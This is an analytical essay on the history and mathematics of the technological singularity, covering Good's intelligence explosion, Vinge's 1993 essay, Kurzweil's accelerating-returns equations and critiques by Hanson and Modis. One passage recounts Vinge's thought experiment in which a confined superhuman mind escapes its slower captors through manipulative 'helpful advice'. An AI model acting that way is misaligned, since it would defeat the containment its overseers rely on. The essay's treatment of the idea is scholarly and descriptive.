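# The technological singularity and a superintelligence with access to all recorded human information

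## What the scenario claims and where its terms come from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or follow. In the usual account, people build a machine that surpasses them in intellectual work. The machine designs a better machine, or a better version of itself, and the cycle repeats until it produces a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual work. People often also claim that such a system would master everything humans have recorded.

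A machine that reads everything and a machine that improves itself are separate ideas, and they came from different people. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil combined them in an interview, *Kurzweil, Ray*, on the website of the management writer Tom Peters. He said software would keep improving because machines could go onto the web and "master all of civilization's science and engineering", and because they could read and improve their own source code in a design cycle that keeps getting faster.

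### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The remark is one sentence long and doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam put the sentence before it in quotation marks but paraphrased this one, so it isn't certain that von Neumann used the word.

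The idea of machines surpassing humans came from another line of thought. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The timeline credits the British statistician I. J. Good with describing a mechanism for this in 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) set out the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with that of a baby, and a little more for a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

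*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the definition that later writers quote: an ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must therefore outperform the best person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

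Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write.

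Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, that superhuman intelligence would end the human era. He credited both von Neumann and Good, but thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind.

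Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity is Near* (2005). The idea that machines will master all human records comes mainly from him. The 1999 book forecast that computers would have read all the world's literature by about 2030, and the 2005 book claimed that within several decades information-based technologies would "encompass all human knowledge and proficiency". His singularity also differs from Vinge's. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes it as a future period, not a moment, in which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly, and in which people combine their own brain power with that of machines. He based this on extrapolation from accelerating growth.

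### Three meanings of one word

By this time "the singularity" could mean quite different things. Yudkowsky (2007), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, sorted these meanings into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky lists |
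| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark) |
| Horizon of prediction ("event horizon") | Minds above the human level will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it | Vinge |
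| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other, as Yudkowsky noted, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The horizon school holds that this future can't be predicted. The explosion school denies that progress would keep to its old curve after much faster minds had taken over the research.

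Even among the modest versions, one can be true without the others. Technology could go on accelerating for a century with humans doing all the research and no machine ever surpassing them, which is roughly what Vinge took von Neumann to mean. A horizon could arrive without an explosion, since engineers might build one machine well beyond human understanding that neither they nor it could improve on. An explosion could follow a long period of flat or slowing progress, once machines became good enough to take over their own design. It also need not make everything unpredictable, just as a weak chess player who cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves can still predict quite well who will win.

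Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three ideas, so Yudkowsky simplifies a little when he classes Vinge as the advocate of the horizon. Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware, described the event as a runaway in which intelligent machines create still more intelligent ones, and concluded that "our models must be discarded" once it happens. Much later writing also mixes the three ideas, so it helps to check which of them the evidence for a claim about "the singularity" is meant to support.

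### The singularity in mathematics

All three differ from a singularity in the mathematical sense. There the word means a point where the graph of an equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving useful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* (2023) explains. Some growth equations have such a point at a finite date, and others do not. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size,

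dx/dt = kx,

the result is ordinary exponential growth, x = x₀e^(kt), which gets very large but is finite at every date. The same is true of double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If instead x grows in proportion to its own square,

dx/dt = kx²,

the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and this becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Start with x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year. After five years x is 2, after nine years it is 10, after 9.9 years it is 100, and at year ten the equation has no finite answer. Exponential growth from the same starting values has only reached about 2.7 by then.

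The infinity is a property of the equation. A real quantity that followed the curve for nine years would fall below it before year ten, because energy, materials or construction time would limit its growth, and the equation has no terms for those limits. Physicists take a similar view of black holes. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking describing the singularity at a black hole's centre as a place where the laws of science, and with them the ability to predict, would break down. Vinge's metaphor borrows that failure of prediction and does not require anything infinite. An intelligence explosion does not require an infinity either. In Yudkowsky's strong claim, the ascent reaches superintelligence and then runs into physical limits. Whether a fitted growth curve reaches infinity therefore does not settle whether a technological singularity will occur.

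### Self-improvement and the stock of records

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems repeatedly doing part or all of the work of building better AI systems. The term covers both a program that rewrites its own code and a system that helps its developers train a successor. The time each round takes, called the generation time, depends heavily on what the systems are improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because each round only requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories. Recursive self-improvement could continue for decades with modest gains from each round. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the gains rapidly accelerate.

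Recorded human information is everything humans have fixed in a lasting medium, whether or not it is digital, public or true. It includes a physics journal, a box of parish registers in a cellar, a company's confidential test results and a forged letter. It excludes tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but have not written down, or cannot. Kurzweil's phrase "all human knowledge and proficiency" therefore covers more than any collection of records could hold, because much proficiency is tacit. An editor raised this point in a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems because they can take clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

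The present-day systems closest to the scenario are language models, which can use records by training on them or by looking them up. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that such networks extract patterns from a dataset without the programmer really knowing which ones. Developers begin by cutting a huge body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the settings slightly to make that token more probable. After a great many repetitions, the settings hold much of the grammar, facts and habits of reasoning in the text, but imprecisely, so the model may reproduce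 a famous passage word for word and garble an obscure one. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks with a score. To look up records, software around the model searches the web or a private archive and places the passages it finds in the model's input, so the model can work from the exact wording. Looked-up text does not change the settings, and it is gone when the task ends unless the software stores it.

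Good imagined much the same division of labour in 1965. The core of the machine would be an artificial neural net that learned from experience, and it "might as well" also have a large and comparatively slow information-retrieval installation, which would add little to the total cost. He reckoned that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already hold that many, so storage did not worry him. He thought the near-magical part of human memory was the ability to recall the right item when it is needed.

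### The scenario as a chain of steps

Put together, the scenario makes four claims.

1. The loop runs away. AI systems improve AI systems, quickly enough and for long enough to produce a superintelligence.
2. The records are reachable. The system can get at the whole stock of recorded human information, including what is on paper, behind a password or under legal protection, and can process that much material.
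3. The records yield new knowledge. A reader of everything could work out things that no human has worked out, for instance by joining published findings that nobody had connected.
4. The system, or people using it, can act on that knowledge. A correct idea for a drug or a machine still needs laboratories, materials, money and usually somebody's permission.

The runaway loop is independent of the other three claims. AI systems might become superintelligent by helping each other improve at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without consulting historical records such as parish registers. Machines could also hold vast records without the loop. Good described this in 1962 as the outcome to expect if his main forecast failed, with machines reaching a ceiling at only "a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store". He thought that even these machines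 would almost certainly transform scientific research. The three claims about records build on one another, because a system needs access to records before it can draw conclusions from them and act on those conclusions.

The claims are logically independent, but in practice the self-improvement loop and the records could well reinforce each other. A more intelligent system should get more out of the same archive, which includes the whole published literature on how to build AI. Evidence for one claim is still not evidence for another. A benchmark on which AI systems speed up AI research, for example, doesn't measure how much medical knowledge sits undiscovered in old journals. The full scenario also requires all four claims to hold. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%.

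## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence would end the human era

In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His argument requires only that human thinking no longer drives progress, though he thought human extinction was one possible result.

### From faster hardware to a runaway

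Vinge took the existence of four routes to superhuman intelligence as an extra reason for confidence that it would be achieved. The number of routes gives less assurance than it seems to, because by his own account every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would hold back three of the four.

Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate a date between 2005 and 2030. He reasoned that nobody was likely to build a machine with human-level intelligence before hardware matched the human brain. Since the software would take many false starts, he expected the machine to arrive only once hardware was well past that point.

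Nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that participants disagreed about this at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to close and a factor of ten billion about 66, which means hardware would match the brain around 2012 or around 2058.

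Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would then speed up. Natural selection tests a design by letting an animal live or die with it, so the world acts as its own simulator. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads and reject most bad ideas without trying them, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster would bring a change as large as the one from the lower animals to humans. These machines could also work on creating still more intelligent ones, in even less time.

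The analogy explains why a faster simulator could help, but it doesn't give a rate. A simulation's accuracy is also limited by the facts put into it. Even a very fast thinker would still have to cool a piece of a new alloy to find out whether it cracks in the cold.

Vinge concluded from the runaway that existing models of the future would fail, which assume that people choose what to invent and roughly how fast to adopt it. He saw no reason to expect the new machines to remain people's tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he could describe what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two, only by analogy, and he chose the rise of humankind.

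### Faster minds and different minds

How badly the models would fail depends on what "superhuman" means. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a different and more capable kind of mind. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

He introduced the weak kind while arguing against Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who had suggested that people could confine such machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in at home, with limited access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Five minutes of the captors' time would give the prisoner about nine and a half years to think. Vinge thought that, over years of thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.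 He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years of thought.

Vinge used a dog to illustrate the strong kind of superhuman intelligence. A dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably still not arrive at any human insight. He added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

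A weakly superhuman mind would be much easier to predict than a strongly superhuman one. It would resemble a very good research institute with centuries to work. Its results might come shockingly early, but people could have reached them eventually and could, with patience, check them. People might lack the concepts to follow what a strongly superhuman mind was doing. Vinge pictured such minds communicating far faster than speech or writing allows, copying and merging pieces of themselves, and expanding or shrinking their sense of self to suit the problem. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

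But Vinge's analogy with evolution mostly supports the weak kind of superhuman intelligence, a human-like mind that runs faster. The analogy is about faster simulations, and his own dog example shows that speeding up a mind can leave it with the same limits. Somebody would still have to work out how to rewire a fast human-like mind to make it strongly superhuman. Vinge's stronger claims about unpredictability depend on that extra step, which he argued for much less than the speed-up.

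### Where information comes in

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for the routes to superhuman intelligence that build on people, raising human ability with tools, networks and direct links to computers. He wrote that every time people get better at finding information and passing it on, "in some sense we have achieved an increase over natural intelligence." His example was a person with a PhD and a good workstation, who could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

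The qualifier "in some sense" matters in that sentence because the workstation hasn't changed how well the person reasons. The person and the machine do better as a team, and a test that allowed the workstation would measure that gain. By that standard, a library or a search engine also adds to intelligence, even if it has none itself.

Vinge thought that building on human minds would probably be much easier than creating pure AI, because those minds already work. He proposed projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and local networks on which a group could share databases and work almost as one organism. He thought the worldwide internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He saw its connectivity, bandwidth, computer speed and archives growing, with millions of intelligent people connected to it.

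So a growing stock of accessible records could help bring about Vinge's singularity, but he never said that any human or machine must have access to all of it. His own examples suggest that full access is unnecessary. He specified that the PhD's workstation could be off the network, and the prisoner escapes with very limited data.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals could form a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved a habit of treating competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

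### How the singularity could fail to happen

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen, and returned to it for years. In 1993 he mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, along with the possibility that neurons are much more powerful than they look. If any of these were right, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work behind each new generation of chips. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The period might feel like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

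The next version came out of a debate in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did. In his replies, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best achievable effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

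E = k log H.

Under that rule, increasing hardware power from 1,000 to 10,000 units improves the software as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000. If hardware power grows exponentially, log H grows linearly, so even decades of rapid progress in chips would improve software only at a steady, modest rate. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, and he pointed out that he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

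Vinge thought the singularity might not happen. In a later email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a very fast takeoff from large numbers of small networked devices as the most likely outcome and "no Singularity" as the second most likely.

Vinge (2007) gave a fuller account in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, which described an "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then see little reason to buy more advanced hardware, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law stops without reaching a physical limit. Simple, regular parts such as data storage keep improving the longest. The result is some excellent audio-visual entertainment and some very large databases, "but without software to properly exploit them".

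He described three long-run futures for such a world: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a repeating cycle of disaster and recovery. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

Vinge had also suggested in 1998 how to tell which outcome was more likely. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if people went on building systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems came out of non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Today's language models fit the second description better, since developers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. That counts against the particular failure he feared, but it isn't evidence that a runaway will follow, because a method that overcomes one obstacle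 can still be stopped by another.

### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it by law or custom only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He also argued against building safety rules into the machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the version without them.

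Vinge predicted that holding back would hand the advantage to someone else. The slowdowns in AI development in 2026, and the calls that year to pace it, bear only indirectly on this claim. A company that pauses a project, fixes a problem and starts again only delays the outcome, and a company that stops while its rivals carry on is doing what he said would be futile. His prediction would be refuted only if every developer able to build superhuman intelligence held back for as long as the danger lasted, even though each could gain by cheating. The slowdowns do count against the cruder idea that competition leaves developers no choice at all.

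Winning the race is also worthwhile only if the winner can use the machine, but Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. A government that believed him would have much less reason to race. His claim therefore depends on enough competitors expecting to stay in control, or fearing a rival's machine more than their own. Enough of them may well think this way now, but their beliefs can change.

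In the 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a race between two states with military superintelligence programmes. Each is convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and in the final hours they take very big chances. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". He hoped for a soft takeoff, which his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describes as a transition lasting years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end.

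By then he was also more careful about inevitability. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly certain, Vinge replied that he badly wanted to agree, which made him wary. He noted that many successful ideologies have combined "this is good" with "this is bound to happen", whether or not it was true. Even in the 1993 essay, he left some room for choice. The singularity might be as unstoppable as an avalanche once it started, but small things could set it off, and people still had some say over the starting conditions.

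### What economics and selection can still predict

In the 1998 debate, critics most often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge liked to compare people facing such minds with goldfish facing people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because people can think abstractly and goldfish can't. A creature capable of abstract thought should be able to understand something about a more intelligent one, if only slowly and in outline.

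Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions. He retreated to the milder claim, which he considered very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. He even found Hanson's more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman being would be no deeper than a human mind, but would have extraordinarily good "intuition" because a huge hidden system would sort and connect vast amounts of information for it.

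Hal Finney, a participant in the email debate, used the example of butterflies to show how partial knowledge can be useful. Butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals. Since some people try to catch butterflies, that crude rule predicts what matters to a butterfly fairly well. Finney suggested that people might predict some superhuman behaviour in the same way, perhaps with Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution. For example, if many superhuman systems compete, those that are good at getting resources and copying themselves should become common, whatever else they think about. This reasoning depends on competition, so it is little use for predicting the behaviour of a single system with no rivals.

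Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, made a similar kind of prediction from economics, modelling world growth through the supply and demand for investment. In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits how much people invest, while in a possible fast mode the only limit is the world's wealth. He suggested from historical trends that the world might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. Such a model can be used to predict growth without predicting what superhuman minds would think or want. Its weak point is the assumption that human nature sets the supply of investment, which Vinge would expect to fail if machines came to do much of the saving.

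Vinge later read an article by Hanson on the economics of the singularity and praised its "spectacular insights". In the passage Hanson quotes, Vinge added that weirdness still leaks into the later part of the discussion. By then the two held fairly similar views on this point.

They disagreed more about timing. In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson accepted that superhuman progress might be "qualitatively less understandable". He said most thoughtful people would grant that technology could become very strange over a billion years, but Vinge expected that change within a few years and supported this mainly with the analogy with evolution. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900 while human brains ran at the same speed, and that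 computer processors had then become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of growth.

Finney answered that many things affect growth, and that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made much difference. In 1998 they did only a tiny share of the thinking on Earth, but in a few decades they could do most of it. Hanson replied that even then, if computing power kept growing at its current rate and came to dominate the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

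In his next message, Vinge laid out and ranked his scenarios but didn't defend the speed. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle", saying that as far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did. That's a little harsh on the essay, which does give a reason to expect acceleration. But Hanson was right that this reason doesn't by itself justify expecting it within months.

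## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating growth

Hanson complained that Vinge had not justified the speed he expected, and Kurzweil tried to justify it from the historical record. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its pace rises exponentially. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He also argues that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

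### Old technologies level off and new ones take over

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows forever. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau once engineers have exhausted its potential. Another technology then continues the growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the overall pattern as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before.

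His best example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They ran on five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. On a chart where steady exponential growth would be a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend.

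Kurzweil also claims, much more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. His best-known line, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, comes from this claim. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the total is about 20,500, which is probably how he got his figure. A bigger problem is that critics can't check the claim, because nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress" as they can measure calculations per second per dollar.

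The law also doesn't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when an old one levels off. Kurzweil conceded this in 2006, when he wrote that anyone extending an exponential has to make sure the technologies to support it are available and "will not saturate". Showing that the growth will continue therefore also requires a separate engineering argument about what comes next.

### The equations in the appendix

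The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the law into a small mathematical model. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge as it pertains to designing and building computational devices". The model starts from two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and the second makes the growth of that knowledge proportional to computing power. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential:

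W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. A better chip design and a faster algorithm might each make a computer ten times faster, and together make it a hundred times faster. The second assumption is less cautious, because it implies that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. If discoveries get harder to make, growth will be slower than the model predicts.

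He then adds the resources people devote to computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now a double exponential, where A is a constant set by the starting value:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Suppose knowledge starts growing at 10% a year and resources double every ten years. The growth rate is then 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty. By then knowledge has grown about 24,000-fold, compared with 20-fold if resources had stayed constant. All the extra acceleration comes from the assumption that resources (N) keep doubling, which the model doesn't explain. If spending on computing levelled off, knowledge would return to ordinary exponential growth.

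The appendix also fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. With S as calculations per second for $1,000, it can be written as

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This implies a doubling time of about 3.6 years in 1910, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.1 years in 2005. To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil compared it with the computing capacity of the human brain, which he estimated at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁹ for a simulation of every connection between neurons. At one doubling a year, computing power grows by this factor of a thousand in about ten years, so his dates for hardware are not very sensitive to errors in the brain estimate, provided the growth continues.

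Some of the equations he considers do run to infinity. One is dW/dt = W², and he notes that any power of W above one has the same effect. He rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the data so far look like a double exponential. Instead he adds a term of the form W log W, by analogy with networks. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user goes up but doesn't double. He takes the value to each user as proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

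dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The appendix prints the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is slightly wrong. If y = ln W, the equation becomes dy/dt = 1 + y, and the exact solution is

W = exp(Ce^t − 1), with C = 1 + ln W₀.

The printed formula solves dW/dt = W ln W, which omits the first term. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because both solutions are double exponentials and finite at every date.

Kurzweil's data do less to rule out infinite growth than he suggests. As W rises a millionfold from 1, the growth rate in his equation rises from 1 to about 15. Under dW/dt = W^1.2, which reaches infinity in finite time, it rises from 1 to about 16. Data on a few dozen old calculators aren't enough to reliably distinguish the two. His real reason for rejecting infinite growth is the physical limit, which would eventually stop a double exponential too.

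### Where access to all knowledge comes in

W in these equations covers only knowledge of how to build computers, which excludes parish registers and most of medicine and law. So even if the model is right, it gives no reason to think that machines will master everything humans have recorded.

That claim appears in the first chapter of the book, in a long list of principles. Kurzweil expects scientists to scan the brain in increasing detail, work out how its regions operate and build software on the same principles. Once machines match human intelligence, they can combine human strengths with their own. Humans are good at recognising subtle patterns, drawing principles from experience and running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines can remember billions of facts exactly and repeat a skill without tiring. Their signals travel at close to the speed of light, at least three million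 times faster than signals in the brain. They can also copy what they know to one another, whereas each person learning French has to start from the beginning.

In this list, Kurzweil claims that machines will use the internet to find, and fully master, everything known to "our human-machine civilization". This phrase covers what machines discover as well as what humans have written down. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a machine from 2048 mentions its access to all human knowledge on the internet. A woman from 2004 asks about machine knowledge, and the machine replies that it thinks of the two as one civilisation.

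Access to all recorded information matters in Kurzweil's argument because he thinks people take in new information far too slowly to keep up with the growth of human knowledge. A doctor can recognise a pattern across the cases she has seen and the papers she has read, but she can't read all of medicine. A machine with her skill and a far larger memory could look for the same kind of pattern across the whole literature, then pass on what it learned to a million copies of itself. It would need both the skill and the memory to find patterns that she can't.

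This is a good reason to expect such a machine to be useful, but Kurzweil doesn't argue for his claims that it would have complete access and complete mastery. The internet doesn't hold every record, and a machine can read conflicting papers without finding out which are right.

Kurzweil also expects machines to reach human-level intelligence before they read everything, using software derived largely from studying the brain. Developers of language models reversed that order by first training networks on an enormous body of text, which gave the models much of their ability. Kurzweil may therefore have underestimated the importance of human records, which helped produce machine intelligence as well as giving it material to read.

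Kurzweil uses machine self-improvement to answer the objection that progress can't keep accelerating because humans would be unable to keep up. He replies that machines will take over the work before that happens. His forecast therefore relies on some kind of intelligence explosion to keep the curve rising once humans reach their limit. The growth of computing before 2005, when humans did the research, can't show that this handover will work.

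### Modis and the ceiling

Kurzweil supports his broader claim about the pace of progress with charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. To show that the pattern didn't depend on his own choice of events, he combined fifteen lists from different sources. He also used an analysis by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events in such lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

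Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, reviewed his book in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006). He recalled that he had once thought he was the first to discover the subject. He then found that it had a growing following, but he kept his distance because its members sounded unscientific to him.

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, gave what he considered the simplest objection: every exponential that represents real growth turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, has the equation

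dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L),

where L is the ceiling. While x is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. The bracket then shrinks, and growth stops as x approaches L.

Modis applied this to what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", where growth begins to look explosive. He calculated that the knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. At that point, an exponential that matched the early growth is about 15% too high, so the gap is visible. Modis concluded in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that growth can continue by only about a factor of ten after the knee. He added that the US economy had already stopped growing exponentially.

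He is surely right that growth has a ceiling. Kurzweil agrees, since he expects his law to hold only until intelligence has come close to "saturating" the matter and energy nearby. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and the knee is a poor guide to that. Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which people notice an exponential trend, which depends on who is looking and how the technology affects them. They might notice it when the trend is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, or a billionth.

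The physical limit on computing may be very distant. In a comment on *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the economist John Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, a reader named Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. Reaching that limit from Kurzweil's figure for a brain would take more than a hundred doublings, and engineers could easily run out of money or workable designs long before then.

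Modis's argument about the milestones is stronger, because his prediction differed from Kurzweil's and could be checked. In 2002, he forecast that the rate of change was about to stop rising and start falling. He had fitted a logistic curve to milestones from thirteen sources, including himself, and put its peak at around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) wrote that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. Under the logistic curve, the next one was due around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

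I count this against Kurzweil, though not heavily. Modis relied on his own judgment of whether anything since 2002 ranked with the transistor or the structure of DNA, and a breakthrough's importance often takes decades to become clear. Someone writing in 2026 might well treat capable language models as a milestone, one that would fit neither set of dates very well.

The milestones are also weak evidence for acceleration. People remember the recent past in far more detail than the distant past, so a list of important events will tend to cluster near the present even if the real pace was steady. Combining fifteen lists evens out disagreements about dates but doesn't remove a bias they all share. The computing data don't have this problem, so they support Kurzweil's argument much better.

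### Kelly and the view from any date

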